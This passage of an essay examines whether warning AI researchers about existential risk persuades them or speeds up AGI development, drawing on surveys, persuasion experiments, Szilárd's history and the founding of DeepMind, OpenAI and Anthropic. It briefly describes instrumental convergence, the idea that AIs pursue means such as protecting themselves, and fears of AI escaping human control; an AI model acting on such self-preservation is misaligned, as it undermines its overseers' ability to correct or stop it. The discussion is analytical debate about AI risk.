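The same commenter found Muehlhauser's manner alienating and potentially condescending, because he had filled one paragraph with LessWrong jargon and links and quoted something Yudkowsky had once "proclaimed". Private_messaging, who warned about crankery under Muehlhauser's post, made a harsher version of this complaint and added that complicated ideas mainly impress people who understand them even less than the speaker does.

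His main example was the popular LessWrong argument about quantum mechanics. Carl Shulman partly agreed with him, conceding that the many-worlds interpretation "doesn't help much" within the formal framework at issue, and said this was fairly widely known on the site. Another commenter, Will_Sawin, thought the question too subtle to condemn a whole organisation over. Both replies are fair, but a physicist who saw the popular argument first might leave before finding the correction.

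John Maxwell's advice to begin with a few sympathetic researchers would have helped here. Someone who worked on AGI could have warned Muehlhauser that Wang would reject his definition of intelligence, a dispute that took up much of their exchange. Berg's history also supports the advice, because he went on to lead the effort that restrained his field. But people who already agree may be poor judges of what will persuade their colleagues. Wang agreed with nearly everything on the opening list and was still not persuaded.

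### How worried AI researchers are

Surveys give a better idea of how common concern is. In 2023 AI Impacts, where Grace now runs a recurring survey of AI researchers, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. According to its October 2025 *FAQ*, the invitation did not mention risk, and the organisers paid people to take part so that the answers would not come mainly from enthusiasts. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one.

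Some researchers objected to the survey's questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine learning researcher Tim van Erven regretted taking part because the survey invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how it would happen. Others suspected that worried people were more likely to respond. AI Impacts therefore looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was also 5%, so committed worriers cannot explain the result. But someone who has barely considered the question may say 5% to mean "unlikely", which is weak evidence of concern.

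A larger survey gives a different impression. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024 from people who had posted AI papers online. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI will follow human values or stay under human control. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, ahead of misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Asked separately, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

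O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3% as a corrective to talk of extinction. The figure is compatible with the other survey's median estimate of 5%, because a researcher who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe can still worry more about fake news. O'Donovan's survey is probably more useful for Muehlhauser's purposes, since people are more likely to act on their main worry. But it is also more exposed to bias from who chose to reply. Its 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the responses in the analysis came from only about 4% of the 99,516 people invited.

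The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers in May and June 2026. They estimated how likely AI was to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. An expert's concern may therefore depend heavily on how fast they expect AI to improve.

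None of these surveys shows that outreach made anyone worried. The AI Impacts figures give some reason to doubt that it did, because the median chance researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2016 and 2023, despite much public argument about AI risk and the release of ChatGPT in between. The later survey drew on more venues, and a minority could have become much more worried without changing the median. But if outreach had moved the typical researcher far, the median should have risen.

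### Tests of persuasion

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked more directly whether people who know the arguments are more worried. He surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, about a tenth of those he contacted. Two-thirds were academics. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, so agreeing with the first is weak evidence that a respondent is worried.

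Many respondents did not know the arguments. One of these, which Muehlhauser had used against Wang, is "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as protecting themselves. Only 21% had a fair or good knowledge of it, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity.

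The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Some of that may come from the ten or so safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms from their jobs. Worried people may also read more about safety, in which case the concern came first.

Field's survey included an experiment that avoids this problem. He randomly assigned each participant a short text and compared their opinions before and after reading it. One group read the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, another read Joy's Wired essay, and a third read Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future. A control group read a news story that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but Field could not show that the readings had any effect. Only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 for each text, so he could have missed a moderate effect. Still,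 the result is discouraging for the primers and "basics" papers in Muehlhauser's plan. Joy had read several books before he wrote his essay, whereas participants spent only a few minutes on an extract from it.

Long conversations look more promising, though the evidence is less rigorous. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers and presented them with the main arguments about AI risk. Gates had picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two major conferences. Five to six months later, 82 interviewees answered a follow-up message. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

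Gates had no comparison group, and people may exaggerate the influence of someone who has been pleasant to them. Gates also acknowledged that the sample skewed towards friendly people, because few of the invited researchers replied. The invitation had not mentioned AI safety, however, so those who replied had not volunteered out of interest in the subject. Those who had already heard of AI safety were somewhat more sympathetic to the arguments, but the interviews may have had more lasting effects on people who were new to the arguments.

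*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* advises that changing minds takes more individual attention than one would expect, especially with established researchers, who have to fit a new idea into a more developed view of the world. That describes Wang well, and he was the kind of senior specialist Muehlhauser wanted to reach. It is also hard to tell during a conversation whether someone is being persuaded. None of the researchers who later did something new at work had told Gates in the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment.

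## Whether warnings to AI developers speed up the work

Outreach could persuade researchers and still make things worse. Anyone who believes that AI could wipe out humanity must also think it could become extraordinarily powerful. Some of them will want to build it before somebody worse does, or to build it more safely than others would. They bring talent and money into the field and give the people already there a reason to hurry.

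A LessWrong user, playing devil's advocate, made the core of this argument in a later thread about reaching AI researchers. The user thought that people underrated AI's potential and that governments did not yet have large teams "hoovering up all the talent", so news of the danger might start an arms race. Another commenter replied that a warning draws attention both to AI risk and to AI itself. The extra attention to AI might do harm, the commenter said, but so many people already cared about AI that a few more would hardly matter. The reply was that few of those people thought about general intelligence.

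That answer was right about 2012, when hardly anybody with money or power took AGI seriously. A warning could be the first good argument they heard that AGI was possible. But Muehlhauser wanted to warn researchers like Tenenbaum, Legg and Markram, who already knew AI could be powerful. The larger danger was that people outside the field would hear the warning and start working on AGI.

Warnings can also draw people away from building AI. In the same thread, an anonymous commenter who claimed to be an AI researcher complained that groups worried about extinction were taking "smart people who might otherwise have contributed to practical AGI work". But recruiting people to safety research may also speed up AGI work. In 2013 a commenter told Muehlhauser that people who became interested in Friendly AI through MIRI would publish technical papers, which would attract others who cared only about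 the technical problems. The commenter argued that some of this work would advance AGI, since the problems overlapped, and asked how MIRI would "get everyone to stop" if it later decided that this was too dangerous.

### Szilárd and the atomic bomb

Leó Szilárd foresaw nuclear weapons years before anyone could build one, and he feared that Germany would get them first. In the usual account, which Physics World repeats, he persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt, and the letter of 2 August 1939 eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Szilárd worked on the project, but in 1945, when neither Germany nor Japan had a bomb, he organised a petition against using one on Japan. It had little success.

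Katja Grace checked this story in a case study for MIRI. According to MIRI's *New report*, which summarises her conclusions, Szilárd's letter alerted Roosevelt that a bomb was feasible and prompted the creation of an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Historians usually give much of the credit for that acceleration to a British report of 1941, which grew out of a memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists who also feared a German bomb. This weakens the example but does not refute it, because the fear behind Szilárd's letter mattered a great deal even if the letter itself mattered little.

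Szilárd's warnings to other physicists had the opposite effect from the one the acceleration argument predicts. He got colleagues to withhold many sensitive results from publication, and his efforts seem to have encouraged further secrecy. Grace concluded that he probably slowed the German project, though Germany was so far behind for other reasons that this may not have made much difference. The secrecy largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. That paper led several countries to start weapons programmes, so on this account it did more to start the race than the letter to Roosevelt.

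Szilárd's experience somewhat supports Muehlhauser's choice of audience, since specialists who understood the danger were willing to keep quiet about it. But a single holdout undid their restraint. Many of the physicists were also united against Nazi Germany, while AI researchers in 2012 had no comparable common enemy.

### What the founders of the AI companies feared

Of the three researchers Muehlhauser named, Legg had by far the most influence on AGI, but his case is not evidence that outreach works, because he was already worried. In his 2011 interview with LessWrong, he called AI the number one risk of the century and said that human extinction would probably occur eventually, with technology likely playing a part. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* places the interview a year after DeepMind's formation. Legg also gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, a prediction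 he told TIME he first made more than two decades ago. He would often bring up the timing and risks of AGI to see how people reacted, because many found the subject "completely bonkers".

Legg was also in touch with the Singularity Institute before 2012. He and Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, spoke at its 2010 summit and through it met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor. Jaan Tallinn invested too. The Institute's circle probably helped DeepMind more by connecting it to investors than by changing its founders' minds about danger. The founders reportedly insisted on an ethics board before agreeing to sell the company to Google in 2014. Legg stayed after the sale and became DeepMind's chief AGI scientist.

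Tenenbaum stayed at MIT and in 2024 co-wrote a paper on building AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Markram's plan to simulate a human brain won European backing in 2013, with a projected budget of about a billion euros. He lost control of the project about two years later, after hundreds of neuroscientists protested its direction and management. Neither man's later career has any known connection to the Institute's outreach.

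OpenAI fits the acceleration argument much better. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a message from 25 May 2015 in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". They and others founded OpenAI that December.

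Musk said in court in April 2026 that he had talked to Larry Page about AI and felt that Google was not alarmed enough, so he decided that the world needed a non-profit AI developer (Michigan Public, 2026). By his account, a failure to persuade Google's co-founder helped to create a competitor. The rivalry still troubled him in 2016, when he wrote, "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," in an email quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

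Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of AI, which developed arguments that Bostrom and the Institute's staff had been discussing for years. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that the Institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. As a co-founder of OpenAI, Altman was in a good position to know, though he may have been teasing one of his harshest critics.

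Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 out of a similar worry about OpenAI. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), they left mainly because they felt its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some of the former employees Nolan spoke to also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and Tallinn led its first large funding round.

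Amodei heard the Institute's case first-hand on the 2011 call with Tallinn and when he questioned Yudkowsky in 2013. He was sceptical both times, so these conversations do not show that the Institute persuaded him. He told Tallinn that efforts to defuse the bomb might set it off, and some of Anthropic's critics now say much the same about his company.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, thought the company understood the stakes but was "locked in a race to get there first". According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026), he said its people believe "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon, who had also done research at OpenAI, wrote on X that both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Coxon was describing colleagues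 he had come to disagree with, but Altman had reasoned in nearly the same way in his email eleven years earlier.

### How much the companies changed

The founders' statements show that fear of AI led people to build it, but not that AI arrived sooner as a result, because other companies might have done the same work. Google had the money and the researchers, and its staff invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Legg also made his forecast of 2028 before any of the three companies existed, which suggests that he saw a trend that did not depend on who founded them.

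In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic similarly attributes AI progress mainly to the exponential growth in the computing power used for training. But it also says that several of its future founders worked out "scaling laws" in 2019, showing that larger models trained on more data improve predictably. Their team then led the effort to train GPT-3, which Anthropic calls "arguably the first modern 'large' language model". People who worried about safety therefore did some of the most important capabilities research of the period. Somebody else would probably have done it eventually, just as another researcher tends to replace one who quits. They most likely brought powerful AI forward by a few years at most, but nobody can measure this.

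In its defence, Anthropic argues that safety researchers need access to the most capable models. Some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how both change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that people will need such models to prove it. The company acknowledges that this creates "a difficult trade-off", because safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

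Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also generally did not publish its capabilities research. It began deploying Claude after the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Holding back a finished model is better evidence of restraint than a founder's statement of concern. The delay also shows the limits of one company's restraint, because Anthropic had less reason to wait as its competitors advanced.

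Safety research can make AI more marketable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop the method, and companies used it to turn language models into chatbots that people wanted to use. Anthropic acknowledges a long-running debate over whether this "really" was safety research, and says it was. Even if it was good safety research, it may also have given the industry a large boost.

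Anthropic also argues that it influences other companies. A spokesperson told Nolan that it sought "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company could succeed commercially. This is the best answer to the acceleration argument because, if it is right, one careful company could improve the whole industry. Safety policies and published methods are the main evidence for this influence. But in February 2026, amid competition with other developers, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, which were among its strongest promises.

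The record elsewhere is mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade even though its founder, Musk, had helped start OpenAI out of fear of a "Terminator outcome", so a founder's worry about AI does not guarantee a careful company. But DeepSeek and Mistral, which did not grow out of the AI safety movement, also failed, while OpenAI came first for risk assessment. The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against racing to superintelligence, and Mistral complained to Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalises open models.

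Some of Anthropic's harshest critics shared many of its fears. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories charge that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center also accused the company of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and of lobbying to weaken safety bills, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

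If the charge is right, warnings give people a reason to found a company and also help it grow. There is good evidence that they helped with hiring, since Anthropic drew most of its early staff from the safety community. The evidence that they attracted investors is weaker. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the offering, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), but the company's sales probably attracted more of that money than a passage in the prospectus about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" did.

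More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. But the signatures cannot be taken as endorsements of the acceleration argument. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed, and he presumably does not object to faster development.

Fear of AI very probably made some of the work happen sooner. But the clearest cases are Musk, Altman and Amodei, none of whom was an established AGI researcher when he first took up the subject. Their cases are evidence against spreading the warning among ambitious outsiders, but much weaker evidence against private conversations with people who were already building AGI.

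### Appealing to the public instead

In 2012, Timtyler suggested winning over public opinion instead, though he noted that *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had already "had a good go" at it. CWG sincerely asked whether hostile opinion would do much more than force the research underground or make researchers more circumspect, but lukeprog did not answer.

For years, few people in AI safety tried to slow AI down. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, caricatured colleagues who would spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence but thought trying to coordinate many people was delusional. She considered an objection similar to CWG's worry, that criticism might mostly discourage careful companies and leave reckless ones or other countries to finish first. She answered that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human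 trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide, and many countries avoid human cloning without any explicit agreement. She suggested that if enough people condemned dangerous AI work, their disapproval would affect which jobs researchers took, what laboratories allowed and what laws legislators passed.

Her examples show that restraint is possible, but few of those technologies promised as much money or military power as AI. The research has become harder to move underground because the largest models now need enormous data centres, though companies can still hide what they do inside them. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the proposal's six authors, told Axios' *First look*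 that AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work.

MIRI eventually adopted something like timtyler's plan. In 2024 it prioritized public communication and policy over technical research, and in September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. The following month, a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI among the signatories, but none of those companies' leaders.

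By the following summer, many more insiders were willing to support a weaker demand. City AM reported that more than 1,000 AI workers, including Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan, backed an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI. Anthropic employed 533 of the 1,134 people who had signed by 28 July. The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not promise to do so. In November, over 100 protesters still gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI. CWG feared that researchers might go underground, but those who publicly ask for such measures have not.

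Public campaigns may not deserve most of the credit for this change. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that evidence of AI's power and its risks had become "undeniable" in the last few months. His main example was the cybersecurity dangers revealed by his company's Claude Mythos Preview model. People were learning about the power and the risks together, from the systems themselves. That also makes warnings less likely to start a race. In 2012 a warning might have been the first thing to convince an investor that AGI was possible, but by November 2026 investors could see that the stock market valued Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars.
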